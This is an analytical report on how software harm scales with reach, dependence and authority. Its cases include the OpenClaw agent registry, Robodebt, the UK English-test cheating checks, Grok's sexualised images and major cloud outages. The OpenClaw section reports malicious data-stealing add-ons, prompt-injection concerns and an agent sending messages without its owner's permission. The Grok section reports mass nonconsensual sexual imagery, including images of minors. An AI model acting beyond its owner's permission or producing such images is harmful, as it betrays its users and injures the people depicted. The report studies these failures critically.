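Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, used snapshots of the registry from March, June and July to measure how well anyone could police it. The registry nearly doubled in the three months to 22 June, from 33,399 add-ons to 65,175, and 78% of them had no stars or comments from users. The top 10% received 46.93% of all downloads. Their figures imply that add-ons in the top 1% averaged about 20,000 downloads, some 40 times the median of 515, so an attacker who corrupted one could reach far more machines than by corrupting a typical add-on. However, downloads are a loose measure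 of use, and attackers can inflate them. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, reports that Cisco researchers tested a data-stealing add-on that somebody had promoted to the top of the registry.

Xiong and Zhang also compared the three automated scanners whose verdicts appear on the registry. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had covered, and all three flagged only 446. To see which was right, two reviewers judged a sample of 180 by hand. The best scanner caught 61% of the add-ons that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. These figures mean that an owner could not rely on a clean verdict, but not that most malicious add-ons slipped through, because an add-on could deserve a closer look without being malicious.

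### How much harm did OpenClaw do?

The evidence of actual damage is much weaker than the evidence of exposed machines. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that advises the US government on security, investigated four early cases, and in all four, researchers had broken in to demonstrate a weakness. It rated most of the attack techniques as demonstrated and only a few as realised, meaning used in real attacks. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* records active exploitation and data breaches in several countries, but the entry was written by software and gives no number of victims.

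In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that raised a concrete security concern. Some described harm to the owner, such as an agent that sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Others only warned of a danger. The researchers did not verify the reports, and people who lost something may be more likely than others to post, or too embarrassed to post.

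Some theft almost certainly happened, since working data-stealing add-ons sat on a busy registry for days or weeks, but none of these sources gives a figure for the losses. Password theft is easy to miss, and a victim whose account is emptied in May may never connect it with an add-on installed in February. The documented harm is therefore a lower bound, and the number of exposed copies doesn't measure how much harm occurred.

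### When did OpenClaw stop being tinkering?

Steinberger's project had stopped being tinkering by late January 2026, when thousands of strangers were giving it access to their accounts, though he charged nothing. Most of those strangers were still tinkering, each with a copy that served one person. But they ran the same code with the same flaws and took add-ons from the same registry, so an attacker could treat their separate machines as one large system. Users' enthusiasm was enough to create that system without any pressure for revenue.

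Organisations followed quickly. By 8 February Cruz had found copies at internet addresses belonging to healthcare, finance, insurance and government bodies, although an address alone does not show that the organisation relied on the program. The evidence from March is stronger. CyberDesserts reports that Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and told bank employees to declare copies they already had, while local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built on it. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August, let several people share one agent.

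In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said it was good for such a system to reach hobbyists first, because everyone would learn a lot before companies tried it. Some of that learning happened. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities by May, five of them critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an outside audit completed in September found 24 more, none critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action. But the sandbox in version 2.0 was off by default. Hobbyists also had very little time with the system before it reached organisations. Cruz had already found copies at hospitals' and insurers' addresses in scans that ended on 8 February, four days before Shea-Blymyer's remark appeared.

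### Volunteer code that others came to depend on

Long before AI agents, volunteers' code caused trouble because companies had built on it without paying it much attention. On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 small packages from npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers take shared code, to protest its decision to give the name of one of his packages to a company. One of the removed packages, left-pad, was 11 lines long and only added characters to the start of a piece of text. Widely used tools relied on it, often through several layers of other packages, so developers around the world suddenly could not build their software. npm restored left-pad about two hours later. Most websites that were already running kept working, so the harm was mainly lost working time. Koçulu's code had no bug, but withdrawing it was enough to cause the disruption. npm later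 made it harder to remove packages that others use.

Much more software depended on Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021, the small team of volunteers who maintained it disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that had been in the code since 2013 and let attackers take control of machines running the library. Google's researchers first estimated that it affected 35,000 packages in the main public repository for Java, then lowered the estimate to about 17,000. Most of these used Log4j only through another package, so many companies did not know they had it.

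In July 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the Log4Shell flaw. Attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. As with OpenClaw, the number of vulnerable machines did not predict the damage well. Finding and repairing those machines still took a lot of work. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of work for one person, and the board expected some machines to remain vulnerable for a decade or longer.

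### Code that copied itself

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program on 2 November 1988 that spread from computer to computer by itself. It wasn't written to destroy anything, but Morris had misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the extra copies slowed those machines until they were unusable. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though this was little more than a guess. Universities and military sites disconnected themselves from the network. Estimates of the total cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Morris noticed within hours that the program was out of control, and he and a friend tried to send out a warning with instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

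Mirai spread much further. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and two other young men built it in 2016, partly to knock rival Minecraft game servers offline. It took over poorly secured cameras and home routers and made them flood a target with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in 2017 and found that it reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. A program that starts on one device and doubles every 75 minutes would also reach 65,000 in 20 hours, but it would be on only 256 after ten hours, so catching it then would leave far fewer devices to fix.

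Jha published Mirai's code in late September, which let others run it. On 21 October attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit for much of the day. Mirai is an awkward example of a hobby gone wrong, because its makers meant to do harm and earned money from it. It also depended on commercial scale, since manufacturers had already sold huge numbers of the insecure cameras and routers it exploited.

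### Three conditions for large harm

A private project can do large harm when other people depend on it, when it copies itself, or when attackers can use every copy. Dependence is the hardest for an author to see, because users can build on a package without telling anyone. Even an attentive owner can lose control of a program that copies itself, as Morris found. When attackers can use every copy, mishaps that would have affected one owner at a time become a single fault shared by all the owners.

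OpenClaw clearly met only the last condition in early 2026. A person had to install each copy, and few organisations are known to have relied on it. That may be why the documented harm is small for software with so many exposed copies, although it would look just as small if thefts had gone undetected. If companies build services on such agents, or agents begin to install add-ons for one another, the remaining barriers will weaken too.

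These older cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often hobby projects fail. Public registries hold hundreds of thousands of packages by volunteers, and most have so few users that a serious bug would affect almost nobody. Even a simple project can cause widespread harm if enough people depend on it. Left-pad was very simple, and its author caused worldwide disruption by deleting it only because developers had not kept their own copies.

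## Can harm grow while capability stays the same?

The removal of left-pad, an 11-line package, disrupted software development around the world, and governments have hurt people far more seriously with formulas that are not much longer. These cases are close to a controlled comparison because the software stayed simple while its reach or its power over people grew. Other things usually changed too, so each case needs to be checked for other differences.

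### Simple formulas with power over people

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The tax office had records of each person's yearly income, but benefits depended on how much the person earned each fortnight. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which meant dividing the yearly income by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

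Averaging a year's income can create a false debt, as an example with invented benefit rules shows. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $200. A student works for 13 fortnights, earns $2,000 in each and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time, or $6,500 in total. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would qualify for only $100 a fortnight, or $1,300 over the 13 fortnights she claimed. Averaging would therefore produce a debt of $5,200, although she owes nothing.

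Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings. But as Peter Whiteford, who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, explained in The Conversation, many people on benefits don't work standard hours, and for students the tax year doesn't match the academic year. Proving the formula wrong could also be hard. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, the search for overpayments went as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need five-year-old payslips.

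Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It actually collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal, and it took evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

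The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases. Each decision helped one person but left the formula in place for everyone else. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging.

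Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the government had used algorithms to find overpayments before Robodebt. Press reports at the time said that staff had previously followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year, and that by late 2016 the automated system was sending out that many letters a week. Reach appears to have grown roughly fiftyfold with no increase in capability, but the scheme also changed how averages were used. A mismatch that once gave an official a reason to investigate could now become a debt without other evidence. According to the Goulburn Post, the royal commission rejected as untrue former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told this use of averaging was established practice. Robodebt therefore shows the combined effect of giving software more reach and more authority, and the two are hard to separate.

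The Arkansas care-hours algorithm is a clearer case because it made decisions about people who were already receiving home care. Nurses had used their own judgement to set the hours until the state switched to a formula that scored answers to a health questionnaire. Many people whose needs had not changed since the previous year then lost much of their care. The miscalculations that Hoffmann describes affected more than 19% of recipients. They lasted for up to about two years, because Arkansas adopted the formula in 2016 and a state court didn't bar its use until 2018. Far fewer people were affected than by Robodebt, but someone who can't get out of bed without a carer loses a great deal when the carer comes for fewer hours.

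### When people check the software's answer

Having a person review each decision can guarantee little, though governments often promise it after such failures. One example is the British government's response to cheating in English tests. In February 2014 a BBC documentary filmed stand-ins taking the speaking test for visa applicants. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that provided the test, then used voice recognition software to find voices that appeared under more than one name in recordings from 2011 to 2014. Two trained listeners checked each match.

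Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and that the reviewers still upheld more than half of the accusations. She suggests the likely reasons are automation bias (seeing a machine's output as more objective than it is) and anchoring (staying close to an answer one has already seen). However, the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives a different account of the numbers. The software flagged 88% of the 66,471 tests, and the reviewers had at least some doubt about 42% of those matches. The 97% is the share of British tests that ETS finally classed as invalid or questionable.

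The listeners were therefore less deferential than Hoffmann's account suggests, but their doubts rarely led to anyone being cleared. ETS classed 33,663 British tests as invalid, 22,476 as questionable and only 2,222 as valid. People with a questionable result kept their visas but had to take another test and attend an interview to extend them.

The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, deferred much more. Five officials, none of them an expert in voice recognition, visited ETS to see how the checks worked. For two years the ministry revoked visas without an independent assessment of the method, although ETS had never used the technology on this test and had run no pilot. One student told the auditors that the evidence against him placed his test in Leicester, but that his bank records showed he had been in London that day. Officials replied that he could still have sent someone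 else to take it.

Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. An expert working for the students' union estimated that up to 2,000 people might have been wrongly matched, assuming that the software was wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. If a false match required both to be wrong, the combined rate would be 20% × 30% = 6%, or about 2,000 of the 33,663 invalid tests. But this calculation assumes that the listeners' errors were independent of the software's. If the listeners deferred to the software and upheld 90% of its false matches, the rate would rise to 18%, or about 6,000 people. The ministry's own expert estimated fewer than 350 errors, starting with a 2% error rate from a similar test and assuming that the listeners had removed most of the errors.

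There was certainly a lot of cheating. The marks on suspicious tests were unusually high, and courts convicted 25 people for organising the fraud. Yet 100 of the speaking tests that ETS called invalid had scores too low for study in Britain, which is odd if paid stand-ins took them. By March 2019 the ministry had taken action against 25,115 people with a flagged test. About 2,500 had been forced to leave and 7,200 had left voluntarily, some of them for unrelated reasons. The accused won about 40% of the first-level appeals that judges decided, often on grounds such as family life. In the ministry's only analysis of its losses, which covered the first 385, the person had proved their innocence in 17% of cases and the ministry had failed to prove cheating in another 57%.

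Courts stopped the schemes in Australia and Arkansas, but not the British policy. In 2016 judges found the evidence "narrowly" sufficient to make the accused prove their innocence. People were still appealing in 2019, five years after ETS finished its checks.

Reviewers also fail in other settings. Hoffmann describes an American judge who admitted that a defendant's computer-generated risk score had pushed him towards a harsher sentence. Safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system had handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react. The obvious remedies can backfire. Explanations of a system's answer have sometimes made people rely on it more, and people who knew more about AI sometimes distrusted it so much that they made worse decisions.

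### From hobby forums to a button on X

People have been able to make fake sexual images of real people with AI since about 2017. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. After the Grok update of late December 2025, X users could edit a photo by replying to it with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result publicly.

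*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) compares the number of images Grok posted before and after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, 14 times as many. The reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated how many were sexualised.

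| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

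The Center's arithmetic is sound. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. With a sample that large, sampling error would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image affects the total far more. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million includes many images that the reporters' method may have left out. It also did not check whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Many clearly had not, since a researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked at about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported.

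The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000 over eleven days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes in judging age, and even the low end is terrible. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes every image met the legal definition.

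### What changed: cost, ease, audience or capability?

Other tools could already make these images before X added the ability as a built-in feature. Those tools had improved a great deal since 2017, and capability had to reach a certain level before anything like this could happen. But that improvement doesn't explain why the number of images jumped fourteenfold in a few days.

Ease of use and access to an audience explain the jump much better. A hobbyist had to find a suitable tool, often pay for it or run it on a powerful computer, and then find somewhere to share the result. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were in one place, and the feature was free at first. Every public picture also showed other users what they could ask for, and the Trinity College researcher found users coaching one another on prompts. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told Conger and colleagues that earlier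 tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". X had hosted similar material before, though, and Marsh found in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there went far beyond Grok.

The timing helps separate these explanations. The surge began with Musk's post, when the editing feature was already available, although the feature was so new that the effects of its launch and the publicity are hard to tell apart. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Nothing suggests that the model became less capable that day. Fewer people could use it, and those who could had given X their payment details. The public outcry may instead have put some users off. A week later X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website went on making sexual images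 in private, where Conger and colleagues could not count them. Their figures therefore cover only public images on X and probably exaggerate how much the total fell.

Grok made about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days as the Mr. Deepfakes forum had videos at its peak, but the total harm may have grown by much less than a factor of 40. A video takes more work than an edited photo, and many of the forum's videos were pornographic, while many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. However, public posting could make a milder image worse for the woman in it, since Grok often placed it directly under her own photo, where her friends and colleagues would see it.

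### How regulators responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by the third week of January, and several countries blocked Grok, according to Mathrubhumi. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom's investigation reached the decision stage only in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the person had not consented. By then, X had told Ofcom about new restrictions on the chatbot.

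The European Union had not reached a decision by early December either. Its rules require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had filed three such reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month by the end of the year. She blames the weak safeguards partly on a commercial desire for speed and edginess.

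On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual images. Providers must build in safeguards against such use, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU the next day. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the websites show that the capability remains easy to find outside X.

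### Are these cases a fair test?

Like the famous failures of hobby projects, these four cases drew attention because they did a lot of harm, so they don't show how often simple systems cause serious harm. Most simple systems never lead to a public inquiry. Spam filters, for instance, misjudge messages every day for hundreds of millions of people, but those people can usually find a missing email in their spam folder.

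Better technology might also have prevented some of the harm. A system that correctly calculated each person's fortnightly income would have found far fewer false debts than Robodebt did, even with the same authority over the same people. More accurate voice recognition would have protected innocent students. So capability still mattered, even though harm grew while it stayed the same. In Australia, though, the problem was a lack of information rather than a lack of intelligence, and officials could have asked for payslips or contacted employers before they raised a debt.

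Government authority explains the three public cases better than commerce does. The Australian government wanted to save money, but British officials were trying to stop visa fraud, and they relied on a non-profit. These governments could take money, cancel a visa or cut someone's care, and the person could not choose another welfare office or immigration ministry. That power made each mistake more damaging however many people were involved, which is why the Arkansas formula could do serious harm at a small scale. Grok had no such authority over the women in its pictures, and reach explains much more of the harm there.

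Even reach and authority together don't always lead to disaster. Employers often deduct income tax from wages using a formula that assumes the worker will earn the same amount all year. This is close to the assumption behind Robodebt, and it affects far more people. The student who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year would pay tax as if she earned $52,000 a year, twice her real income. But when she files her tax return, the tax office calculates what she owed and refunds the difference, without her having to prove the formula wrong or take the government to court.

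## How does one software fault become a worldwide outage?

Robodebt caused harm while its software ran as officials intended. Software can also hurt people by stopping, and when many organisations rely on the same program, a single fault can stop all of them within hours or even minutes. CrowdStrike in 2024, Amazon Web Services in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026 each had such an outage. AI capabilities played no part in these outages, so they show how much harm reach and dependence can cause on their own.

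### Perrow's normal accidents and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene.

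At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the controls sent the command to close the valve, and the operators mistakenly concluded that it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water. The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a mix-up over exam rooms. Engineers know what will happen if a dam gives way, because a dam is tightly coupled but simple. For systems with both properties, Perrow doubted that safety devices would help much, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. He also thought nobody could manage such systems well, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their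 judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

The main criticism of Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run complex, fast-moving operations for years with very few serious accidents. On an aircraft carrier, for example, officers normally give the orders, but the most junior sailor on deck can halt landings after spotting a danger. The crew therefore combines central and local control, which Perrow thought incompatible. Crews also train constantly, report small mistakes and keep spare people and equipment.

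The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accidental war had happened, as the Berkeley researchers would expect, but Sagan found many near misses, and safety measures had caused some of them. In 1968 a bomber crashed a few miles from the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the radar station so they could report if an attack destroyed it. If the plane had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

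Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's theory has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so people can call almost any system complex after it fails, and an organisation with a good record may not have had its accident yet. But software engineers often publish enough detail to judge whether ordinary care would have caught a fault or it appeared only under a combination of conditions that few people would have thought to test.

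### A cascade in numbers

Suppose 100 servers can each carry 10 units of work and share a load of 800, so each carries 8. When a server stops, the system spreads its work over the others. After 20 have stopped, the remaining 80 carry exactly 10 units each and users notice nothing. If one more stops, the other 79 have to carry about 10.13 units each. That is more than they can carry, so they begin to fail, and each failure adds to the load on the rest until all of them are down.

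The system survives the loss of k servers as long as (100 − k) × 10 is at least as large as the load:

| Load | Share of capacity in use | Lost servers the system survives |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 50 |
| 800 | 80% | 20 |
| 900 | 90% | 10 |
| 950 | 95% | 5 |

A company that raises the load from 500 to 800 gets 60% more work out of the same machines. It also loses more than half of its protection, and this loss isn't visible in the daily running of the service.

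The collapse is out of proportion to the shortage. With 79 servers left, the system is short of only 10 units, so it could turn away 1.25% of the work and complete the rest, which engineers call load shedding. If it tries to handle all the work instead, it ends up completing none of it.

Restarting is difficult for the same reason. If engineers bring back 20 servers while 800 units are waiting, each gets 40 units, four times what it can carry, and fails again. People and programs also tend to try again when they get no answer. If their retries double the load to 1,600 units, even all 100 servers could not carry it, although they had spare capacity before the fault. In 2021 the computer scientist Nathan Bronson and colleagues used the term "metastable failure" for an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause has gone.

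Dividing the servers into separate groups limits how far an outage can spread but makes small outages more common. With five groups of 20 servers, each group carrying a load of 160 can survive the loss of four servers. Losing a fifth takes down that group, and with it a fifth of the service, but the other groups keep running. The undivided system would have absorbed those five losses without any user noticing, but losing too many servers could take down the whole service.

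### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. The software includes AI models, but the update that failed on 19 July 2024 contained pattern-matching rules separate from those models, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The rules belonged to a type, introduced that February, that had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Engineers missed the mismatch because their tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules in July required a specific match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and crashed. It ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

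CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected. CrowdStrike sent the same file everywhere at nearly the same time, so the fault reached each machine directly rather than cascading from one to another.

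Withdrawing the file did not help most of the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's program starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a long recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again.

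Perrow's critics have the better case here. The fault spread too fast for anyone to stop, as he would expect, but it was simple. Either a test with a specific entry in the last field or a check on the number of fields would have caught it. CrowdStrike later added both and began sending such updates to a few machines first.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began when the network address for its database service, DynamoDB, went missing. Many AWS services keep their records in DynamoDB and find it through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that updates those addresses in Northern Virginia, one of the regions into which AWS divides its data centres.

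One program draws up plans that list the addresses, and three independent copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it worked, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB's entry empty. Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

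The automatic system could not repair the empty entry. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted another twelve. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a short-term lease on each server. Many leases had run out, and when DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which took until 5:28 a.m. Pacific time.

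New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some servers before those settings arrived, marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers switched off part of this safeguard at 9:36 a.m. to restore capacity. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began.

The failure also reached customers who had not chosen Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because the service looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Outside AWS, the messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. Most of the harm fell on customers without a substitute, because those who already had rented servers running could keep using them, and those who kept copies of their database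 tables in other regions could still reach the copies.

This outage fits Perrow's theory much better than the CrowdStrike outage does, because the redundant copies made the race condition possible and the health checks removed working equipment. But a DynamoDB fault had already disrupted other AWS services in the eastern US region in September 2015, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes. Ten years later, engineers still had no procedure for recovering the server leases.

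### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, email stopped working for customers of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office software. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the failure hit 74 countries. Microsoft denied that AI agents were responsible, though other outages that month may have been indirectly linked to AI through patches for flaws that AI had found.

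The cause was a change Microsoft made in July to the Windows software on its gateway servers, which connect users to email and other services. Under heavy load, the change made processes on a server wait for each other until the machine locked up. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested the change under load only on older, weaker ones. It had introduced the change gradually over several weeks, and the servers then ran without trouble for more than three months.

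Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists three conditions that exposed the defect: reduced capacity, extra traffic from its chat service Teams, and the North American daily peak. It says this combination was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. The preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated problem from the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

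The example of the hundred imaginary servers shows how ordinary conditions can combine. Suppose a server without the defect can carry 12 units of load, but a server with it locks up above 10. The total load across the servers is 800 units, and Teams adds another 70.

| Condition | Load per server | Result with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 servers missing | 9.3 | Works |
| Extra Teams traffic | 8.7 | Works |
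| Both | 10.1 | Collapses |

Without the defect, each server would have carried 10.1 units with capacity to spare. These numbers are invented to illustrate why testing each condition separately would not have revealed the danger.

Teams had moved its traffic about 15 hours earlier because of its own problems. Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems, and Teams can switch between them as a safeguard. It switched to the one that also carried email, which added load to a service that had no backup. Email could not switch to the other gateway "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

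When servers began to lock up, Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. A separate fault kept the barriers between regions from containing the failure. Engineers received an alert at once, but according to Information Age they took about three hours to establish that traffic had not grown and that servers were missing.

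Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not undo this one quickly because it was months old. Fifteen hours into the outage, engineers began to install a fix that restored the earlier code and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some customers recovered sooner. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) reports losing email for nearly 18 hours.

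Microsoft had taken many of the precautions that CrowdStrike lacked, though the Berkeley researchers would rightly point out that it could also have tested on the machines it actually used and checked its barriers between regions. Its automatic redistribution of traffic would have worked if only a few servers had been broken, but every gateway server had the same defect, so redistribution spread the failure.

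### What the outages cost

Estimates of the losses vary widely, partly because they measure different things. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses for all three outages soon after they happened, which makes its figures the easiest to compare.

| Outage | Approximate duration | CyberCube's estimate of insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Hours to days, depending on the repair | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
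| AWS | 14.5 hours | $38 million to $581 million |
| Microsoft 365 | 24 hours | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |

Other estimates of insurance losses from Microsoft's outage were higher. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) cites $300 million to $500 million from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS and $700 million from the insurance broker Acrisure.

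Insured losses are only part of the total. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (Life.ru, 2026), citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the damage from Microsoft's outage at more than $7 billion. This report is weak evidence because it is second-hand and doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

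*We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports two estimates of Microsoft's own loss. Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, said the outage would cost more than $200 million in revenue, while a CNBC journalist estimated nearly $500 million. Neither figure includes customers' losses, such as missed deadlines.

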